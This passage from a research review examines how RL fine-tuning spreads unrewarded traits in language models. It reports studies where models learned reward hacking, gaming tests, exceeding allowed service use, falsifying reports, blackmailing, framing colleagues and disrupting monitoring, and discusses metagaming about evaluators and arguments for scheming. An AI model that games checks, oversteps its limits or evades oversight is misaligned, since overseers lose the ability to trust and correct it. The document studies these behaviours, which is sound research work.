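Here $A_i$ is the advantage of list $y_i$, and $k_i$ is its gradient overlap with the preference. If $k_i$ is positive, making the list more likely also moves the student towards preferring sloths.

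At the first step, the two students have the same weights and therefore the same overlaps. Averaged over the lists they might sample, the formula splits into two parts:

$$S\approx\alpha\sum_i d_i k_i,\qquad C\approx\alpha\sum_i m_i k_i$$

where $d_i$ is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list and $m_i$ is their average. If a list has an advantage of 1.02 under one judge and 0.98 under the other, $d_i$ is 0.02 and $m_i$ is 1. This is a realistic ratio, since the difference between the judges made up 0.4% to 4% of their total effect. Such small differences can still add up if the lists that the sloth judge favours tend to have positive overlap.

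### From the judge's scores to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, which they call emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means that the judge's animal affects its scores, beyond the variation among judges with the same animal. It was present in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges with different animals also favoured numbers of different sizes, but these were unrelated to the animals' real sizes. These biases largely remained when the prompt said "You hate" instead of "You love", so they came mostly from the animal's name rather than the attitude towards it.

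A judge's bias moves the student in the intended direction only if it favours lists with the right overlap. Kim and Choi call the correlation between $d_i$ and $k_i$ absorption, and it can be negative even when the judge's preference is clear. They fine-tuned judges for elephants and tigers several times, changing only the random seed. With one seed, absorption was −0.41 and transfer was −0.093. With another, they were +0.42 and +0.092. Across 48 combinations of seeds and animal pairs, absorption and transfer correlated at 0.65. But in the main experiment, the setting with the highest absorption had almost no transfer.

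Transfer is the value of $S$ after 80 steps. Each setting had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs. In 17 of the 48 settings, transfer was significant at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so at most about one in twenty such findings should be due to chance. One more setting narrowly missed this threshold, but Kim and Choi count it as established too. All 18 effects were in the judge's direction. Each student showed nine of them, and six of the 18 came from lists of numbers.

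The effects were small, with $S$ averaging 0.035 across these 18 settings. The ratio of the two animal names' probabilities therefore differed between the paired students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 7%. $S$ can detect much smaller changes than counting the animals a model names, which may be why Kim and Choi found transfer in a Llama model.

At the behaviour stage, there is little evidence that the students' answers changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings. In two, the choice of animal shifted towards the judge's preference, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points on the same half-difference scale as $S$. Neither shift is statistically significant after correction for 12 tests, and one of the two settings was not among the 18 with established transfer. In a third setting, the choice shifted away from the judge's preference.

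A preference can shift without changing the answers because the probabilities of different forms of a name shift separately. In one setting, "Warbler" became more likely relative to "Slug", while the plural shifted in the opposite direction. Students mostly answered with the capitalized singular. The transfer was larger in the sloth and lemur setting described above, but it did not affect the capitalized singular.

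### Removing the difference between the judges

A correlation between absorption and transfer doesn't prove that the judge's preference caused the transfer. Kim and Choi tested this in two settings, with eight pairs of runs in each. They gave both students in a pair the same reward, which was the average of the two judges' scores for each list. $S$ fell by 0.107 in one setting (p = 0.023) and by 0.084 in the other (p = 0.031), which removed the transfer, but the students still moved about as far from their starting policy. Doubling the difference between the judges had no clear effect.

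The experiment therefore shows that in a real GRPO run, rewarding one behaviour can change another through shared parameters. No training prompt asked about animals, so answers about animals never received a reward, and the scores for lists could change those answers only through shared weights. But the reward depended on the judge's animal, and the transfer came from that dependence, so the experiment does not show that a trait can change under a reward that contains no information about it.

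Kim and Choi also swapped the judges, so that Qwen judges scored the Llama students' lists and Llama judges scored the Qwen students'. Emission was still present in 45 of 46 settings, but none showed established transfer. On the same pairs of runs, the average $S$ across settings, weighted by precision, fell from 0.016 to 0.002. In eight of the settings where transfer had been established, they also trained students with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, from either family, and detected no transfer.

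The other models' judges gave high scores to different lists than the student's own judges did. For the same candidates, the difference between their scores for the two animals had a correlation of at most 0.12 with that difference for the student's judges. This dependence on a shared model resembles the theorem's condition of shared starting weights. If fine-tuning moves a judge's weights by a small $\Delta$, its score for a list changes by about $\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\Delta\rangle$. If $\Delta$ pointed along $\nabla_\theta B$, fine-tuning would raise the judge's scores for exactly the lists with positive $k_i$. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow that direction exactly, so absorption can be negative even with the student's own model. A judge with entirely different weights has different gradients, and its scores are nearly unrelated to the student's overlaps.

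### Judges that prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with dispositions. One judge's system prompt said that the judge loved being rude, and the paired judge's said that it loved being polite. Other pairs contrasted harsh with gentle and persuasive with neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. This time they measured preference with questions about the student's own manner, such as how it would describe its style.

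Each of the 12 settings had 40 pairs of runs. The table gives the average transfer at step 80 divided by its standard deviation across the pairs. Asterisks mark established effects, and a negative number means that the student moved against the judge's preference:

| Student and lists | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
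| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.51* |
| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | +0.95* | +0.42* |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57* | +0.62* | −0.41* |

Six of the 12 effects were established, four in the judge's direction and two against it. For rudeness, no transfer in the judge's direction was established at the end of training. In Qwen with invented words, such transfer was established earlier in the run, and the probabilities of the model's answers to questions about itself also shifted towards rudeness.

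The measures also disagreed in Qwen with numbers, where the main preference measure ended up on the polite side but the forced-choice probabilities had shifted towards rude answers. Where the choices implied by these probabilities moved towards the judge's preference, they changed by at most one percentage point. All of these tests measure how the student describes itself, not how it treats users. Weckauff and colleagues found that models with similarly harmful behaviour can describe themselves in opposite ways, so the results can't show that any student became ruder in conversation.

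### Why the direction reverses

In the Qwen runs with numbers, the students with the persuasive judge moved towards persuasion relative to their partners at steps 8 and 16, but away from it by step 64. The judge stayed the same throughout, but as the students changed, so did the lists they wrote and how much those lists overlapped with the judge's preference.

A setting with elephants and tigers shows how this can happen. The reward the judges shared pushed the Qwen students towards smaller numbers, and the average number fell from 9.5 to between 3 and 6. Among lists with small numbers, those that the elephant judge favoured more than the tiger judge did tended to have negative overlap with a preference for elephants. The correlation between the difference in the judges' scores and the overlap therefore fell from +0.31 to −0.10. Kim and Choi reproduced 61% to 77% of this reversal by reweighting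 the early lists to resemble the late ones, without changing any list's score or overlap.

Other reversals had different causes. The lists for some prompts lost their variety sooner than those for others, and once all eight lists for a prompt had the same score, they gave GRPO no further training signal. The gradient of the preference also changed direction as the weights changed, so a list that had pushed the model towards elephants at the start could later push it towards tigers.

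The formula still worked when Kim and Choi recomputed the gradient of $B$ during training. They saved 12 pairs of runs at several points and multiplied the gradient at each save by the actual change in the weights up to the next save. This gave the correct sign for the change in $S$ in 59 of 60 intervals. When they used the overlaps from the starting model for the whole run, they got the sign of the final transfer right in only 55 of 102 pairs, barely better than chance.

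Ren's analysis assumed that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable during training, which was mostly true in the digit network but is not true here. Measurements on the starting model were still somewhat useful for predicting averages over many runs. For the dispositions, the three settings with the weakest alignment between scores and overlaps showed no transfer at any step, and in the other nine, transfer began in the predicted direction. But the correlation between absorption and transfer across the 12 settings fell from 0.32–0.46 between steps 8 and 32 to 0.14 at step 80.

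Single runs are even harder to predict. For a given pair of animals, 96% to 98% of the variance in transfer came from the random seed. Steps 24 to 48 mostly determined the outcome of a pair of runs, and transfer over the first eight steps was unrelated to the final value. A developer who trained one model with one judge couldn't rely on the average direction of transfer to predict the result.

The optimizer adds to the difficulty. In Kim and Choi's measurements, 76% to 85% of the ordinary gradient at the first step came through the model's internal state at the first token of the text. This path accounted for only 0.6% to 13% of AdamW's step, and blocking it during training did not stop the transfer. The ordinary inner product was therefore misleading about where the effect arose, as in the three-weight example with a rescaled step.

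### The movement that both students shared

Kim and Choi subtract the common movement $C$ because it obscures the effect of the judge's animal, but it is closer to hitchhiking than the transfer is. $C$ varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as $S$. These are averages over the first eight pairs of runs in five of the settings:

| Setting | Animals | Change under the first animal's judge | Change under the second animal's judge | Common movement | Transfer |
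|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted judge, numbers | elephant, tiger | +0.789 | +0.875 | +0.832 | −0.043 |
| Llama, prompted judge, numbers | jerboa, badger | +0.844 | +0.836 | +0.840 | +0.004 |
| Llama, prompted judge, numbers | sloth, lemur | −0.595 | −0.772 | −0.683 | +0.089 |
| Llama, fine-tuned judge, invented words | sloth, lemur | +0.050 | −0.097 | −0.023 | +0.073 |
| Qwen, prompted judge, invented words | warbler, slug | +0.109 | −0.028 | +0.041 | +0.068 |

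In the first row, writing numbers for 80 steps increased the likelihood of "elephant" relative to "tiger" by a factor of about 2.3, whichever animal the judge preferred. Students with the tiger judge moved slightly further towards elephants than those with the elephant judge.

Several things that every judge rewarded could have caused this. Students learned to follow the list format. They learned to write shorter lists, because each additional token lowers a list's total log-probability. They also learned to write more typical lists, because the judge was almost the same model as the student and its scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with the student's original log-probabilities. Kim and Choi call this last change sharpening, because it concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely.

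These are direct effects on the lists, whereas any resulting change in the preference between elephants and tigers must come through shared weights. Sharpening is a special case because a model that becomes more confident in general may exaggerate the preferences it already had, without any particular link between lists and animals.

Exaggeration can't explain all of the common movement. The preference for jerboas over badgers fell by 0.196 when Llama students wrote invented words for fine-tuned judges, but rose by 0.152 on the same questions when they wrote numbers. Exaggerating an existing preference would have moved it in the same direction both times.

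Format learning can't explain the largest movements either. About 98% of Llama's number lists followed the rules almost from the start, compared with 53% of its lists of invented words, yet the common movement was largest with numbers. Brevity was the most consistent part of the reward for number lists, because 92% of them ran up to the 64-token limit. Kim and Choi think AdamW turned this steady pressure into weight changes with the same sign in every run. The experiment's best candidate for hitchhiking is a shift in preference between animals caused by learning to write shorter number lists.

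They did not measure how much of $C$ came from each cause. Part of its spread across runs is random drift. The common reward also depended partly on animals, since 96% to 97% of a system prompt's effect on the scores was the same for both animals in a pair. A general liking for animals could also have affected the students. Training with a judge that has no assigned preference would help separate these effects.

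The common movement didn't always last. In five of the six settings where Llama wrote invented words for prompted judges, it peaked at between 0.28 and 0.63 around step 24 and was close to zero by step 80, while the transfer remained. Kim and Choi repeated the training without the KL penalty in two of these settings, and the preference largely stopped reverting. In the three-weight example, a penalty on the training prompts had no effect on a behaviour that never came up in them. Here the penalty reversed much of the change in such a behaviour, presumably because restoring the original probabilities of the lists also restored some of the weights behind the preference. In Qwen, the penalty made the movements smaller but did not reverse them.

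For dispositions, the common movement would show whether 80 steps of writing numbers make a model ruder regardless of what the judge prefers. The established effects in the 12 settings can't show this because they are differences between paired students. Both students in a pair could have become ruder, or both more polite, without any change in $S$.

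## Rewarding rule-breaking in reinforcement learning, and what else changed

The judges' hidden preferences moved the students only slightly, but the paired judges also gave almost the same scores. Rewarding open misconduct gives a much stronger signal. Fine-tuning on insecure code showed that misconduct learned by imitation can spread to unrelated situations, and several teams have tested whether rewarded misconduct spreads as far. Most of them rewarded models for reward hacking on programming tasks, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task.

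### Imitating harmless cheating

In 2025, Taylor and colleagues provided a supervised comparison with a dataset called *School of Reward Hacks*. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes it as having 1,073 tasks of 35 types, including 100 coding tasks. Each prompt states a grading method that is easy to exploit. One prompt is for a thank-you note that will be graded by counting phrases like "grateful", so an answer can score well by repeating them. In the coding tasks, a program can pass the tests by storing the expected results instead of computing them.

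Taylor and colleagues filtered harmful behaviour out of the examples and fine-tuned several models on the rest. Puri and Prakash (2026) report in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that GPT-4.1 still became misaligned in other ways, though not every model did. The remaining examples were harmless, such as a padded thank-you note, so the model can't have copied its later misconduct from them. The result fits the inference account, since the examples suggest an author who cares more about the score than about what the user wanted. However, the models were trained to imitate examples, not through reward.

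### Rewarding a model for breaking its constitution

Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. They first gave some copies of it "character training" on a written constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so they make it easy to see how much of the constitution the model still follows after later training.

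Character training combined synthetic documents about the rules, supervised fine-tuning, and 60 steps of GRPO with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. The constitution had three versions. The "bare rules" give no reasons, the "assigned rules" bind the model because its constitution says so, and the "value-grounded rules" derive everything else from loyalty to America.

The researchers then rewarded two kinds of rule-breaking. In one, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests written in a particular style and lost reward for answering the same kind of request written plainly. In the other, it worked on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. These included repairing real software, rebuilding part of a code library, and solving competition problems whose tests it could see and sometimes edit. Each run had 50 steps, with eight attempts at each of 40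 tasks per step.

Both kinds of training worked. Khursheed and colleagues measured cheating on new coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no correct solution can pass. On one such set, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Character training did not prevent the increase. The rate reached 52% in the assigned-rules model and 13% in the value-grounded model.

The unrewarded behaviours changed much less:

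- In an agentic test, the model works as a company's email assistant and can do harm, for example by forwarding confidential documents to an outsider. After training on harmful requests, every model took harmful actions more often. After training on hackable tasks, they did so slightly more often.
- A benchmark called MASK puts the model under pressure to tell someone something it believes to be false. Training on harmful requests increased lying in the original gpt-oss-20b but barely affected the character-trained models. After training on hackable tasks, lying rose from 18.6% to 29.4% in the assigned-rules model, but only from 18.2% to 20.0% in the value-grounded one.
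- Capability hardly changed. Scores dipped slightly on instruction-following after the first kind of training and on science questions after the second.
- Egregious misalignment on the eight standard questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every run.

Khursheed and colleagues sampled each of those eight questions 25 times, so 0.5% is one answer in 200. A model with a true misconduct rate of 1% would still show no misconduct in about one such test in seven. The result is more convincing because it held across all the runs, but it doesn't rule out rare misconduct in any one of them.

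The hackable tasks came from an earlier project, which had used them to train two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, without any character training. Both models learned to cheat often and also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of general misconduct stayed near zero. Both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. This is fairly direct evidence that the effects of imitation training can spread further than those of reward training in the same model, although the two kinds of training also taught different things.

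### What ordinary bug-fixing changed

To find out which side effects came from rewarding misconduct, Khursheed and colleagues trained two of the character-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing for the same number of steps. The grader restored the original tests before checking each answer, so the models gained nothing by editing them.

| Unrewarded behaviour | Assigned rules, before | Assigned rules, after bug-fixing | Value-grounded, before | Value-grounded, after bug-fixing |
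|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure | 18.6% | 25.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Harmful actions as an email assistant | 9.6% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Picks the American company | nearly always | 59.5% | nearly always | 77.0% |

Harmful actions did not increase, so their rise in the other runs probably came from the rewarded misconduct. A second control supports this. The researchers kept the special style of the training requests but made their content harmless, and the rate of harmful actions ended 6 to 11 percentage points lower than after training on the harmful requests.

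Lying did increase, but in the value-grounded model it rose more after training on bug-fixing (4.5 points) than on hackable tasks (1.8 points), so rewarded cheating can't be the main cause in that model. The bug-fixing figures come from one run per model, and a second run might show a smaller rise or none.

Lying fell during the early stages of character training, was back near the original model's rate before the bug-fixing began, and then rose past it. The bug-fixing might have made the model forget what it had learned about honesty from the constitution, a case of the forgetting that Zhang and colleagues considered, but such forgetting wouldn't raise lying above the original rate.

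Alternatively, the reward may have favoured dishonesty. A model that stops and admits it can't find the bug gets no reward, while one that keeps going and announces a fix is sometimes right. If so, confident claims would have had a positive advantage, and the lying on MASK would be a rewarded habit carried over to new situations. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that, in small models, automatically checked rewards can teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether unsupported claims in the bug-fixing samples went with higher scores.

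Bug-fixing had mixed effects on cheating. Both models cheated less than before on one set of impossible coding tasks. On another set, the value-grounded model's cheating rate rose to 6.4%, while the assigned-rules model's stayed at 0.5%. The assigned-rules model did game more of the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts, 30% instead of 23%.

### The country and the cheese

The national preference is a better test of hitchhiking than lying is, because it is hard to see how fixing bugs could have rewarded or punished it. In the test, the models had to choose between companies such as IBM and Fujitsu. After character training they nearly always chose the American one, but 50 training steps of repairing code reduced this to 59.5% and 77.0%.

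The preference eroded whether or not the reward opposed the constitution. In the control with harmless requests, the final rates ranged from 18.8% to 89.0%, partly because some of the models started with a weaker preference. When, on some of the prompts, a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution, the range was 18.8% to 52.3%, so the reward didn't visibly protect the preference. Those prompts were mostly chat and borderline requests, which rarely give a model a chance to take America's side. As with the penalty on B in the three-weight example, a reward for a rule can't directly maintain behaviour that doesn't come up in training.

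The cheese preference mostly persisted, ending between 90.0% and 99.7% in the same control. The one large exception was among the runs on hackable tasks. The assigned-rules model picked the listed cheese in 359 of 360 answers after one run, but only 46.4% of the time after a repeat of the same training.

Khursheed and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two preferences. The original model may already have learned to stay neutral between countries but not between cheeses, so further training could easily restore its neutrality about countries. Questions about which supplier a business should use are also closer to ordinary assistant work than questions about a cheese board, and may have more in common with the answers that training was changing.

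Measuring in percentages could account for part of the difference. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of both preferences by 3. A preference that started at 99.9% would still appear in 98% of answers, while one that started at 97% would fall to 62%. The test can't distinguish a preference that training didn't affect from one that started so strong that weakening it barely changed the percentage.

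For the same reason, the consistent fall is weak evidence that training pushed the preference in a particular direction. A preference near 100% has almost no room to rise, so even random changes in the weights would look like a steady decline. A more informative test would be to give the original gpt-oss-20b the same bug-fixing training and see whether it came to favour either side.

No version of the constitution preserved the model's preferences consistently better than the others. If side effects followed the reasons a model has learned for its preferences, the value-grounded model's taste in cheese and its loyalty to America should have faded together, because its constitution derives the taste from the loyalty.

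Harmless training can also weaken a more important preference. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them, to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. They trained it on 1,000 such pairs, then tested it on pairs of sound and harmful advice in eight subjects. The original model never preferred the harmful answer, but the retrained one did in 9.5% of pairs, and the average gap between the two scores shrank from 37 points to 3. The retrained model's representations of sound and harmful answers had also become much more alike at the point where it computes the score. This was supervised training, but it shows how a preference can weaken even when nothing in the training opposes it.

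### Cheating that did spread

Other reinforcement learning experiments found broader misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The system prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. After 24 steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

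They measured misconduct in ten ways. Eight were scores from an automated auditor, which led the model through 101 scenarios. Of the other two tests, one gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, and the other gave it a chance to frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned on the average of these scores. Runs that never discovered the cheats showed no such increase, so the cause was the cheating rather than the training itself. The researchers repeated each condition four or five times.

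Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a patchier effect. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and were trying to reproduce a result from Anthropic with open models. They trained two Olmo models and two gpt-oss models on hard programming problems with three available cheats, which the prompt described but told the model not to use. These are the misconduct rates in their most misaligned runs:

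| Model | KL penalty weight | Standard misalignment questions | Disrupts monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 1.3% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 1.2% | 7.0% | 27.0% |

Most models did worse on the last two tests than copies trained the same way with the cheats disabled. But gpt-oss-120b barely changed, and in another setting, where it had also been given synthetic documents about the cheats, its misconduct fell.

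The rates depend heavily on the test. All four runs, including the one with gpt-oss-20b, the model Khursheed and colleagues used, look almost harmless on the standard questions. A near-zero score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well when it has a job to do and something to gain.

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code. This raised its overall misconduct score by about 4 percentage points and hardly affected its answers to the standard questions. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, the same model's overall score was 6.4% in the run shown above. In this model at least, rewarding cheating seems to have caused about as much broader misconduct as fine-tuning on insecure code did, although the 6.4% comes from one of the worst runs.

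### Rule-breaking that pays, and rule-breaking that doesn't

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested whether rule-breaking spreads from one kind of work to another. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on simulated office and software tasks. The instructions stated the rules, and the model could always finish the job while following them, but breaking them earned more reward. In one task, it could get more work done by using an outside service more often than it was allowed to.

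When only work was rewarded, violations of that limit rose from 27.1% to 75.0% of attempts. The model also became better at its job when the extra use was allowed. Most of this is a direct effect, because the violations earned reward. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the rules, profitable violations reached 97.9% on restricted tasks after 128 updates.

The spread to other kinds of work is closer to hitchhiking. In one test on software reports, the trained model repaired the software completely and then rewrote truthful reports by hand, which the rules forbade. The habit carried over even though no attempt in that test earned more by breaking the rules than an honest attempt could have. Another model, trained to work with validation reports, exploited flaws in 68% of attempts on an outside set of tasks, up from 32%, but Shen selected those 25 tasks as illustrations,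 so the figures aren't typical rates.

Restraint also carried over to new tasks. When Shen subtracted a fixed penalty for any violation, the model learned to respect limits on resources, and it then committed fewer violations on new tasks in which approvals expired partway through. It finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone, though both models completed all the work. The tests covered only conduct during tasks, so they don't show whether either model became ruder or less truthful in conversation.

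### Explanations for the milder spread

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which might limit how far misconduct spreads. Training on a model's own answers partly had this effect for Dubiński and colleagues, but Jose and Stastny's models became broadly misaligned despite learning the same way. Puri and Prakash describe a more direct comparison from 2026, in which Jørgenvåg and colleagues matched the samples used for GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. GRPO produced stronger misalignment than supervised fine-tuning once a short warm-up had made the rewarded behaviour common enough to reinforce.

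Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the same idea with a misaligned teacher. In one condition, the student copied the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. In another, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only supplied a probability for each token. The student picked up more misalignment in the second condition. Probabilities for every token carry far more information about the teacher's dispositions than a pass-or-fail test result would. When on-policy training is mild, the reason may therefore be that the reward carries little information, rather than that the model wrote the samples.

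Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that misconduct often appears only late in fine-tuning. The number of steps can't explain why Khursheed and colleagues got almost no broad misconduct in 50 steps, since Jose and Stastny got it in 24. How thoroughly the model learned to cheat is a more likely explanation. Jose and Stastny's models cheated nearly every time on their training problems, while gpt-oss-20b cheated on 38% of one set of new problems. These rates come from different tests, so the real gap may be smaller.

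The model family clearly has some influence. The gpt-oss models resisted misalignment in several experiments, but gpt-oss-120b became misaligned through supervised fine-tuning, and gpt-oss-20b often disrupted monitoring after one of the runs with cheats. The similarity between training and test also matters. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers in every combination of three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice or writing summaries. Misconduct spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. If this also holds for reinforcement learning, a model that learns to cheat as a coding agent should misbehave more as an email agent than in a chat about its wishes, and the results from gpt-oss-20b fit that pattern.

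The explanation with the best experimental support is that the spread depends on how the model interprets cheating. Jose and Stastny repeated their training with inoculation prompting, adding an instruction that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models cheated just as much, but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. This matches the result of the educational control for insecure code. Golechha and colleagues did not find the same benefit in Olmo 7B, where misconduct was highest with some of the instructions that permitted cheating.

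Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model's answers became favourable to reward hacking, and it generated arguments for it in debates. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct, even though their content contradicted that link. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what will change when training rewards it.

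Linking reward hacking to a new trait was easier. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward-hacking models as consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their outcomes. Training on these documents combined with reinforcement learning made the model's answers to ethical questions much more consequentialist, but neither did so alone. Although the reinforcement learning rewarded only passing coding tests, it changed the model's moral reasoning because the documents had already linked reward hacking to consequentialism.

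## Whether reward can strengthen strategic dispositions as a side effect

The models that Jose and Stastny rewarded for cheating later misbehaved in ways that tests could detect. A side effect would be harder to deal with if it strengthened a disposition that stays hidden during training. The main example is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to gain power or keep its goals later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how training might produce scheming.

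A strategic disposition is a tendency to choose actions for their effect on something outside the task, such as a grade, an overseer or the model's own later training. Scheming is one example, and reward-seeking is a milder one. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or it may use the approval to protect some other goal, which would be scheming. A forum post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, argues that current models probably try to please the grader without ulterior motives.

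### The argument for scheming as a side effect

The argument has three premises:

1. Planning ahead and modelling the grader help a model solve the problems that training rewards, and scheming uses many of the same weights.
2. The overlap is positive, so learning to solve those problems makes scheming more likely.
3. Nothing in training reverses the increase.

If all three were true, a developer could grade every answer correctly and still end up with a model more inclined to scheme. The evidence for them is uneven. Reasoning about graders grows during training, but it is much less clear that scheming grows with it.

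### Reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning model o3. This part aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about scoring or monitoring that lies outside the scenario's own story. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits a program.

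The training included no alignment tests. But when OpenAI gave the model such tests, the share of samples in which it said its alignment might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run. This share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, though metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that gives the model a chance to falsify logs, metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

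The reasoning also responded to incentives, so the model wasn't just repeating a phrase it had picked up. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and it referred more and more to being evaluated during training. There was no such increase when scoring below the threshold would block deployment instead.

These results support the first premise, since a habit that develops on engineering tasks can appear in alignment tests only through shared weights. But they are not a clear case of hitchhiking, because the habit may have earned reward during training. OpenAI suggests that metagaming is broadly useful for getting high reward. If guessing what the hidden tests check helps a model pass them, reward strengthens the habit directly, as with double-checking in the maths run. In that case, only the habit's spread to the alignment tests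 is a side effect.

A strategic habit can grow this way even if the grader checks only whether answers are right. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. They rewarded correct answers whether or not these matched the suggestion. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, they had almost no effect at the end. The model learned to defer to the user when deferring made reward more likely. That is a direct effect of the reward, although Soubki and colleagues count such cases as "trait hitchhiking".

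o3 also did not misbehave more as it reasoned more about graders. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model fills in a survey about upgrades it would like, then gives a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended near its starting level, which was already high. The researchers found no sign of the hostile persona from the emergent misalignment experiments, and the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

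### The sign of the overlap

OpenAI tracked what the model wrote, which can't show whether the gradients for rewarded answers point in the same direction as the gradients for scheming. There are reasons to doubt the second premise, which is that they point in the same direction.

One objection is that scheming takes more reasoning than reward-seeking. A reward-seeker only has to work out what earns reward, while a schemer also has to keep track of why it wants the reward and check whether seeking it is still the best way to reach its long-term goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that this extra reasoning may atrophy or never develop if training never uses it, which would leave a model that seeks reward or something close to it. Carlsmith similarly notes that the extra reasoning makes schemers slower, although their goals could be simpler.

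The atrophy argument needs something that removes unused reasoning. A computation that doesn't influence any training answer has a gradient of zero, so reward alone doesn't weaken it. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, could weaken it. New learning could too, by overwriting weights the computation depends on. Like hitchhiking, this would be a side effect of shared parameters, but it would weaken the unrewarded computation rather than strengthen it.

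Soubki and colleagues provide some evidence that traits uncorrelated with reward change little. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with GRPO on school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. The five that had correlated most positively with reward before training generally became more active, and the five with the most negative correlations became less active. Five control features with correlations near zero stayed close to their initial levels overall, though some changed temporarily.

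This is reassuring about those features but has little bearing on scheming. The researchers measured the features only on maths answers and trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the features' activity on a given text could not change. The features could become more or less common only if the model wrote different answers. The test would have missed a disposition that appears on other prompts or depends on changes in earlier layers.

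### Two sources of long-term goals

A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, Carlsmith's word for the period over which training makes a model sensitive to the consequences of its actions. Such a goal could arise in two ways.

A long-term goal could arise independently of training-gaming, which means aiming for high reward because one understands how training works. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. It might come to value coins collected at any time, because in training this works as well as valuing only those collected within the episode. Once it understands its situation, it behaves well so that training does not change this goal. Alternatively, training could create the long-term goal because the goal motivates training-gaming, which raises reward.

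Hitchhiking could contribute to goals that arise independently. It plays no part when a long-term goal motivates rewarded behaviour, because the reward then strengthens the goal directly.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why long-term goals might arise on their own. Goals don't come with a time limit by default, and someone who wants a problem solved doesn't usually stop caring after five minutes. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, so a goal limited in those units could still extend past the episode in calendar time. But training doesn't push a model towards caring about the distant future, and it penalizes the model when this caring reduces reward. A model that spends a five-minute episode writing an appeal for the world to solve the problem within a century scores badly. Carlsmith thinks one of the weaker parts of the traditional story is its assumption that a sufficiently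 ambitious goal will arise independently.

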